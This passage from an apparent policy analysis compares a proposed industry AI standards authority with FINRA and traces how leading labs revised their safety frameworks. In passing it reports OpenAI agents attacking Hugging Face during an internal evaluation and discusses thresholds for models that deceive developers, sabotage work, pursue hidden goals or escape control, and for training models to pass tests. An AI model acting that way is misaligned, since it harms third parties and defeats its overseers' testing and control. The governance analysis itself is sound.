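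OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on the Hassabis proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had not explained how the body would enforce them.

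Some news aggregators have since described the authority as formally launched. By 4 December 2026 neither the companies nor any established outlet appears to have confirmed this, so it is safer to treat the authority as a plan. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August. He is now Google DeepMind's chair and intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

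### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities, and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

Federal law gives these activities their force. A brokerage firm that deals with the public must generally belong to FINRA. To change a rule, FINRA files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve most changes before they take effect. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself. FINRA examines its members, can demand their records, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm must stop doing most of its business.

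A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024, at a preliminary stage of a case brought by Alpine Securities, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. American courts expect the government to supervise a private regulator more closely when the regulator has more power over a company's survival.

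| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary review, later compulsory | Three founders, presumably voluntary |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most changes | The body writes the tests; no approval procedure | Presumably the body alone |
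| Board | Public members outnumber industry | Independent majority | Unknown |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Presumably the companies |
| Checks | Examinations of firms | Tests of models before release | Testing standards and certified auditors |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no access to the US market | Unknown |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then the SEC and the courts | Not covered | Unknown |

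The companies could still add some of these features to their plan before launch, but they can't create the legal ones on their own. A developer expelled from a voluntary authority would lose its certificate but could keep selling its models. Expulsion would have some effect if customers or insurers insisted on the certificate, as they might, but probably much less than expulsion from FINRA has.

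Expelling a member is also harder for a small body. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without endangering itself. An authority with three founding members might lose a third of its income if it expelled one of them.

### Who votes and who pays

An independent majority on the board does not guarantee control. Suppose an authority has eleven board members, six of them independent and five from industry. If a simple majority can adopt a standard, the independents can do so on their own. If the charter requires two-thirds, the same board needs eight votes, so any four industry members can block a standard.

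Someone must also choose the independent members, and in a field this small, many qualified people have worked for the companies, own their shares or hope to work there. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by three specialists, including former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, warns of "composition drift" even at FINRA, where public members can acquire conflicts of interest after they join. Fixed terms and a ban on taking industry jobs for a few years afterwards would help, but would make the posts harder to fill.

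Hassabis's board has seats for industry, government, technical experts and open-source developers, but none specifically for consumers or workers. A more open alternative already exists, though it will probably be slower. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited government, academia and civil society as well as industry to work on a consensus standard for frontier AI.

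The Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compares the funding arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is only partly fair, because a bond issuer could choose a lenient agency from among several. A single authority would have no competitors, though its funders could still threaten to leave.

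One proposal is to split the funding. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. This deals with the worst conflict of interest, but it depends on finding a government or charity to pay for the standards. New York has another solution. Large developers there will fund a state office through a compulsory charge, and industry money is less of a problem when the companies cannot stop paying.

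### What happens when a model fails

Hassabis's essay does not explain what would happen if a model failed a test while participation is voluntary. The company could presumably release the model anyway, and outsiders might never find out, because the essay does not propose publishing the results. It only encourages developers to publish model cards with technical details.

The body would be unwise to publish everything. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous, and Hassabis wants the body to develop secret tests so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. Nguyen and his co-authors add that an authority with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. The body could still publish the names of the models it tested, whether each passed, and whether the developer released a model that had failed. Ignoring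 a result would then do some damage to a company's reputation.

The timing also limits how strict the tests can be. "Up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a company could hand over a model three days before its launch and still comply. Even a full month is short for some tests, such as the laboratory trial described earlier, which would need about 730 novices to measure a model's effect to within 5 percentage points. For the May order, AI companies had reportedly pressed for 14 days instead of the government's 90, so 30 falls between the two.

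A test before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a review tied to release dates would not have covered that attack. The authority's planned standards for incident reports might have required OpenAI to disclose it, but only afterward.

A developer whose model fails will appeal the result, but a developer whose dangerous model passes has no reason to appeal, and nobody else may have the right to. Appeals would then correct the authority's mistakes only when it had been too strict. Allowing government institutes or outside evaluators to challenge a pass would help correct decisions that were too lenient.

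### What rivals may agree

Competition law limits what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can do together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, American courts usually condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. Courts are more tolerant of joint technical standards, and weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. The three companies could probably agree on a common biology test or a form for reporting incidents, provided other developers could use them on fair terms. An agreement to delay all their next models by six months would be much riskier, because it resembles a limit on output.

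Good intentions may not protect the companies from competition law. An engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring had helped to pack a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of the association's code. The Court refused to exempt the company from competition law, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. Safety-minded companies that outvoted a smaller rival on a sensible standard would be in a better position, but they would want a record of their technical reasons.

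A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection, including lower damages, if they notify the authorities and use open, balanced, consensus-based procedures with a right of appeal. A body controlled by three companies might not qualify. Even if it did, the protection would not extend to the companies that take part.

Government supervision can protect more conduct from competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' fixed commissions, normally illegal price fixing, were exempt because Congress had given the SEC power to regulate them. Without such a supervisor, the authority would have little legal protection for the coordinated slowdown, the most ambitious part of Hassabis's proposal. The companies could ask Congress for an exemption, but they would then still need a law.

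### Would a private authority be better than nothing?

The most convincing reason to let the companies try is their expertise. Nguyen and his colleagues have several doubts about the plan, but they agree that the people able to test frontier models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work in the private sector. Hassabis argues that only substantial industry funding can attract such people and pay for the computing power. The body he proposes would also be fast, updating its tests perhaps every three months, whereas an ISO standard takes about three years to write.

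A common minimum could also help careful companies, because each of the three would lose less by being thorough if it knew that the others ran the same tests and reported the same incidents. This benefit depends on who joins. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not among the founders, and TechCentral notes that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies to submit their models. No authority can recall a model after a company has published its weights.

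Critics expect companies to write standards they find comfortable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that developers' knowledge should inform the rules. But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". It cites developers' retreat from safety commitments over the past year. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause fits this description. Former Meta executive Nick Clegg and Bill Gates have also criticised self-regulation, according to Stan.

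ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal regulator whose standards could never fall below a level already set. A private authority could put the same rule in its charter, which would be good evidence that it was serious. But a board that can never lower a standard will hesitate to set a high one, especially when nobody yet knows what the right level is.

Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He said nobody disputed the need for guardrails, and that the disagreement was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a stake in the outcome too, since Cohere's framework scored lowest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues and would probably need the most work to meet any serious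 standard. But his point about participation is sound, because companies outside the founding group would have to live with tests designed around the founders' models and budgets. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most start-ups, unless the board lowers the benchmark for what counts as frontier.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, is more concerned that the authority would take the place of a law. TechCentral reports that he has warned that a companies-only process gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something", and that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion". He noted that comparable international financial bodies worked because countries or banks that ignored them faced real penalties.

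The authority could also gain legal influence without any new law. If it is the first to certify auditors and publish a method, that method may become the default for Illinois's yearly audits and for the outside audits under the White House accord. This would be useful if the method is demanding, but if auditors only have to check paperwork, the companies will have weakened the Illinois law without lobbying against it.

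### Amodei's federal agency

In a June 2026 essay described by TechCentral, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a stronger alternative: a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Axios observes that he and Hassabis agree that Washington should regulate their companies and differ mainly on who would hold the authority.

That difference would affect nearly every choice above. A company could not resign from the agency, a failed test would have a definite consequence, and a developer could challenge the decision in court. The agency could enforce a delay without exposing the companies to competition law, because they would be obeying an order instead of making an agreement.

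The agency would have its own weaknesses. Creating it would require an act of Congress, and the administration has shown little interest. Its former senior AI adviser Sriram Krishnan told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". The government could also use blocking power for political ends. After the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that it could use the same tool against any company that became inconvenient. A statute with fixed criteria and prompt court review would reduce this danger, but the government would keep its export-control powers under either plan.

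A federal agency would also depend on the companies. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would face the same shortage of experts, and in its first years it would probably use whatever tests were available. Anthropic's part in the private authority is therefore compatible with Amodei's proposal, but it gives the three companies a good chance of writing the first tests a federal agency would use.

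## Do companies strengthen or weaken their own frameworks as public rules arrive?

Companies do both, often in the same revision. The leading companies have added new risks, reports and reviewers to their frameworks, but have also loosened the promises most likely to delay a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to satisfy the new laws, so the laws have changed their original frameworks less than one might expect.

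### Anthropic before version 3.0

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 1.0 set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes most of the later changes.

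| Version | Added | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for automated AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards; more outside advice | Fixed testing rules; automatic safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
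| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing major | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; safety roadmaps; threshold for sabotage by AI systems; commitments that depend on rivals | Pledge to pause; firm commitment to stronger security; radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | More power for Anthropic's oversight trust to demand outside reviews; notice of every redaction | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff guaranteed to see unredacted reports |

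Version 2.0 is an early example of a company loosening rules it had found hard to follow. Version 1.0 required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would stay well short of a dangerous level until the next test. In its changelog, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results.

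Anthropic argued that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet confidently predict the right buffer. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic could have kept a cruder buffer and labelled it provisional. Once the number was gone, outsiders could no longer check whether Anthropic had kept enough distance from a threshold.

The change in version 2.2 was smaller but awkwardly timed. In the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model would add little to that danger.

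### What version 3.0 gave up and what it added

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its framework as a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0 replaced that promise with two lists, one of Anthropic's own plans and one of recommendations for the industry.

The gap between the lists is clearest for novel chemical and biological weapons. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop such a weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, and to share policy recommendations with governments. For the industry, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, which is meant to withstand most attacks by states. The old policy presented some of these stronger measures as Anthropic's own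 commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make a strong case, Anthropic will delay until it can too. It will also try to adopt any better safeguard that a rival introduces at comparable cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. In the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing.

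Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up ahead. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available before the trial finished. Governments had moved slowly, and according to RAND, no company could yet meet the strongest security standard, SL5.

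In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add a less flattering reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

Their first reaction to the new version was "rather negative". They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a candid report would not bring the public scrutiny that breaking a pledge would have. They also worried that other companies would drop their pledges too and ignore the additions. On closer reading they became more positive, because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, they doubted it would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

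The additions are substantial. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. No other leading company did this in a structured way when Williams and Freund wrote. The roadmap sets dated goals, such as the red-teaming goal Anthropic declared complete in October, but Anthropic calls these public targets, not hard commitments. A Risk Report also explains a decision Anthropic has already made, whereas the old pledge was supposed to constrain that decision.

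### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a company can change a requirement just as it may be about to apply. Under version 2.2 of its framework, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, based on AI doubling the pace of progress.

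In July, Anthropic clarified that the higher threshold would be met only if overall progress had doubled in speed. If AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it equally, the threshold would not be met. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase. The company argued that it wanted to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady rate of progress would not indicate.

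Like Anthropic, xAI has done this. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for cyberattacks, that Grok 4 exceeded them in July 2025, and that the final framework of August 2025 left them out.

More to its credit, Anthropic then gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and a good deal of other unpublished data, though it had apparently not yet declared that any model had reached the threshold at which outside review becomes compulsory. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

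Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's filing, which based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A report dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report concerns only that model, while the filing concerns the company's research as a whole.

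Although its policy no longer required a delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reproduces his post, also reports that Anthropic had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic was evidently still willing to slow down after dropping its pledge to pause, but nobody outside the company can hold it to a voluntary delay if it ends the delay too early.

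### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, released in beta in December 2023, graded models from Low to Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2, released in April 2025, kept only the High and Critical levels. It added criteria for deciding which risks to track and made AI self-improvement one of its three main categories. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for users.

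Version 2 also added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements in response to rivals' releases. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgement.

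The clause is in tension with OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. As METR quotes it, the threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release doesn't change that baseline, but under the clause it can lower the safeguards required for OpenAI's next model.

Strict safeguards at one company do little to stop a novice from getting instructions if the same help is available elsewhere. OpenAI's defenders can make this argument, but it applies much less to some other risks. If a rival's model might escape its developer's control, OpenAI does not make the world safer by guarding its own model less carefully. Two companies with such clauses could also each cite the other's weaker safeguards to justify reducing its own, which would be another form of risk creep.

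Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025, version 2.0 added recommended security levels and an approach to models that deceive their developers. The company also presented its safeguards in that version as recommendations for the industry, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. In September 2025, version 3.0 added harmful manipulation, covered misaligned models in more detail, and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

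Anthropic had a similar escape clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, it was a footnote in version 1.0 that covered only an extreme emergency, but under version 2.0 Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. By April 2025, all three companies therefore had some way to respond to careless rivals. Version 3.0 reversed Anthropic's default, so it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

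### Separate documents for the law

Companies have mostly used new documents for changes made expressly to comply with public rules. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, and describes it as part of how it meets requirements in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic now states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will address any additional or different legal requirements elsewhere. The policy uses its central term, "catastrophic risk", in the ordinary sense and leaves California's definition, which sets thresholds for deaths and financial damage, to the compliance documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves a similar purpose to Anthropic's compliance framework.

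Both companies therefore kept their voluntary text beside the legal one. OpenAI says its voluntary text is still the more demanding of the two. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. Two months later, version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, which the policy had listed as a subject under assessment but never as a full category. California's definition covers all of these in some form, so on these risks the law now requires something that Anthropic's voluntary policy does not.

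Anthropic's voluntary framework still provides for more public disclosure than SB 53 or the European code. Williams and Freund note that its Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that companies must send to the authorities under those rules. The authorities receive that information in confidence, while Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions.

The current Responsible Scaling Policy, however, has no incident-reporting deadlines like those in California's law and the European code. It does give staff a channel to report breaches of the policy, and it protects them from retaliation. The missing deadlines may not matter much, since the legal duty applies anyway, but someone who reads only the policy will miss some of the company's firmest obligations.

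Google DeepMind's new category of harmful manipulation is harder to classify. The company added it two months after the European code made it compulsory to address manipulation as a risk, and the timing suggests compliance. Google DeepMind presented the category as the result of its own research on how AI systems manipulate people. These explanations could both be true.

### SaferAI's ratings

These histories show the direction of changes, but not how strong the frameworks were. The most detailed ratings come from a study by Stelling and colleagues, which SaferAI, a French non-profit, published in December 2025. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four groups that count equally. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for only acknowledging it, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary provision. One researcher scored three of the groups and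 another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
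| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the median framework and one combining the best provisions is largest in governance, which covers questions such as who can overrule a release and whether internal auditors review the decision. Companies could adopt these provisions without a scientific breakthrough. If Google DeepMind had matched Anthropic's governance score and changed nothing else, its overall score would have risen from 20% to about 30%.

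A company cannot improve much on other gaps by copying its peers, because they all share them. Hardly any framework commits a company to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four of the main risk areas that SaferAI suggested, but OpenAI, oddly, scored higher for coverage because it divided the risks from autonomous models more finely. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and they published the reasons for every score so that readers can check the ratings.

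SaferAI's ratings can't show whether frameworks improved as the rules arrived, because the 2024 edition scored all of a company's public documents and the 2025 edition scored only its framework. Anthropic's version 3.0, which came after the 2025 edition, would probably lose points for the missing pledge and gain some for its Risk Reports. Scoring the companies' new legal documents on the same 65 criteria would be a useful next step, because several criteria resemble provisions of the European code.

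### Rules, legal exposure or competition?

These changes have three plausible explanations. Public rules may lead companies to strengthen their frameworks, legal exposure may make companies promise less, or competition may drive both the strengthening and the weakening. The dates of the changes provide some evidence.

| Date | Public rules | Change by a company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | California's governor has just vetoed SB 1047 | Anthropic replaces fixed testing rules with general ones |
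| April 2025 | The latest draft of the European code makes manipulation a compulsory risk | OpenAI drops persuasion and adds its adjustment clause |
| September 2025 | The final code is two months old | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation |
| December 2025 | SB 53 is about to take effect | Anthropic publishes a compliance framework |
| February 2026 | SB 53 has been in force for eight weeks | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause and adds Risk Reports |
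| August 2026 | The EU can now enforce its rules | OpenAI pauses some training and announces a rewrite |
| November 2026 | New York's law is about to take effect | Anthropic delays its next model |

Dates alone cannot show whether public rules caused companies to change their frameworks. The leading American developers all faced the California law and the European rules at the same time, so there is no similar company without those rules to compare them with. Smaller developers are exempt from California's main duties, but they differ from Anthropic and Google in too many other ways to be a useful comparison. Companies also took part in drafting many of these rules and could prepare years ahead, so a change that came before a law may still be a response to it.

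The best evidence that public rules strengthen company frameworks is the new documents, which would be unlikely to exist without the laws. The evidence from older frameworks is weaker. OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the same European code but changed their frameworks in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI later signed the code, which increased its obligations on manipulation, but it did not strengthen its voluntary text on the subject. The frameworks also influenced the laws.

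In February 2026, just after California began to penalise large developers that break their own frameworks, Anthropic replaced a pledge with goals that it expressly declined to call commitments. I suspect that legal caution affected the wording more than the decision. Companies had been loosening their promises since 2024, before any of these laws applied, and Anthropic's stated reason was that governments had done too little for it to count on rivals being bound. Anthropic did not cite legal advice, but that doesn't rule it out, because no company would readily admit to weakening a safety promise on its lawyers' advice.

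The risk of being sued can also make a company disclose more. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, that it had met its research threshold. It might have announced this anyway, but securities law gave it a strong reason to do so.

Competition explains more of the pattern than the other two. It accounts for why all three companies have escape clauses and why they retreat mostly from costly promises, such as pausing and stronger security. It can also explain improvements. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but OpenAI published a framework within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so within eight.

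This explanation deserves a little suspicion because it is the most comfortable one for the companies, blaming someone else for every retreat. It also doesn't easily explain the pauses of 2026. OpenAI held back its largest training run after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and its tests had suggested that Astra might reach Critical. Anthropic delayed its next model while Google was releasing four new ones in about a month. In both cases the danger had become harder to ignore, and the companies accepted a setback that their rivals did not share.

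Anthropic's latest rule gives a rough idea of how long a delay the company will accept on its own. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

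## What makes a voluntary standard strict or lax?

Anthropic voluntarily accepts a much shorter wait than its chief executive wants the law to impose on everyone. How much a company will accept depends on what happens if it refuses and on what its rivals have to do. Economists and political scientists have studied this for about thirty years, mostly by looking at pollution, and have described several mechanisms that make voluntary rules stricter or laxer. They did not have AI in mind, and each mechanism fits some AI developments better than others.

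*Private Regulation in the Global Economy* (Büthe, 2010) distinguishes between those who call for private rules, those who write them and the "targets" who have to follow them. These groups can overlap. In AI, the largest developers often belong to all three, so their incentives matter more than they would if someone else wrote the rules.

### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) examines when a polluter and a regulator would agree on a voluntary target if the alternative were a law that might pass. Later models cite their follow-up journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), as a starting point. Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, some deal always benefits both sides, and that the deal is generally more demanding when the law is more likely to pass.

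Suppose a law would require a company to make a safety effort of 10 on some scale, and the cost of complying is the square of the effort. The law would then cost the company 100. If it has a probability p of passing, its expected cost is 100 × p. A voluntary deal lets the company choose its own methods, which saves money, so a voluntary effort of v costs only 0.64 × v². The company will accept the deal if it costs no more than the expected cost of the law:

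0.64 × v² ≤ 100 × p, so v ≤ 10 × √(p / 0.64)

| Probability of the law | Expected cost of the law | Highest voluntary effort the company accepts | Average effort without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 64% | 64 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 100 | 12.5 | 10 |

If a law has a 25% chance of passing, the company would accept more than half of what the law would require. It would accept that much partly because the voluntary route is cheaper, but mostly because a deal at 6.25 avoids the last few units of effort, which are the most expensive. At a 64% chance, the company would accept as much as the law would require, even though the law might not pass.

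These figures are ceilings, the most effort a company would agree to. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) shows that there is also a floor, the level at which the regulator would do just as well by trying to pass the law. If the regulator cares only about average effort, the floor is 2.5 when the law has a 25% chance of passing. It is a little lower if pushing a bill through the legislature uses up staff time and political favours. Any deal between 2.5 and 6.25 leaves both sides better off, and their bargaining power determines where in that range they settle. If they settle at the midpoint, the company's effort will be about 4.4, well below the 6.25 it would have accepted.

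The company can improve its position by adopting its own policy before the talks begin. Suppose that policy requires an effort of 3. The regulator now has less to gain from a law, so it pushes less hard for one, and the probability of a law falls from 25% to, say, 15%. The highest effort the company would accept in a deal then falls from 6.25 to about 5.6. But the lowest effort the regulator would accept rises from 2.5 to about 4, because it already gets an effort of 3 without a deal, so the tactic helps the company only if the regulator bargains well. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, early self-regulation makes the public worse off if a negotiated deal follows, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. It makes no difference to the public if the regulator can affect how strict the law is but not whether it passes.

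A deal can also prevent a stricter law. The regulator in the example was right to accept an effort of 4.4, because the average without a deal was 2.5. But if the chance of a law would have risen to 64% a year later, the public has given up an average of 6.4. This risk is greatest when the regulator promises in return not to legislate. In the model, that promise distinguishes a negotiated agreement from self-regulation.

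Companies do not always make more voluntary effort when a law becomes more likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes companies that restrain themselves just enough that a political campaign isn't worth its cost. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) examines how this depends on the chance that a bill would pass. In an example with the same law, voluntary effort costs as much as compulsory effort, and a campaign costs an advocacy group the equivalent of 1 unit of effort.

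| Chance that the bill passes | Voluntary effort that keeps campaigners at home | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | Make the effort |
| 50% | 8 | 64 | 50 | Do nothing |
| 80% | 8.75 | 77 | 80 | Make the effort |

A small concession will satisfy the campaigners when the bill will probably fail. If the bill will probably pass, even a large concession costs the company less than the law would. In between, the campaigners want a lot and the company would rather risk the bill passing. Lyon and Maxwell also found that uncertainty about how much a campaign costs can make companies do more. They suggest this explains why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, when the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits.

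The evidence for the basic mechanism is reasonably good but indirect. Maxwell and his co-authors used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their toxic releases more when membership rose. But members are also customers and neighbours, and companies may have been responding to pressure from them as such.

When several companies could avoid a law through voluntary effort, each would like the others to make that effort. Segerson and Miceli found that this can prevent an agreement. In the model in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000), however, the government threatens a tax if the industry as a whole misses a target, and some companies still have a reason to take part even though the rest benefit without contributing.

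Lobbying can also change the probability of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats that probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. A company that lobbies the chance down from 25% to 4% also lowers the most it would accept in a deal from 6.25 to 2.5, so it benefits even if no bill comes to a vote. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because opponents have already blocked something stronger. Such programmes are likely to be weak from the start.

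In AI, the threat of a law could explain why most leading American developers signed the European code, since the legal duties behind the code would bind them anyway. But eight weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, which doesn't fit that explanation.

### The reputation of a club

A company that takes safety seriously has trouble proving it, because outsiders cannot see most of what it does. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats voluntary programmes as clubs that solve this problem. Members meet the club's standard, and in return they share a reputation that non-members cannot use. A company joins if that reputation is worth more to it than the money and effort needed to meet the standard.

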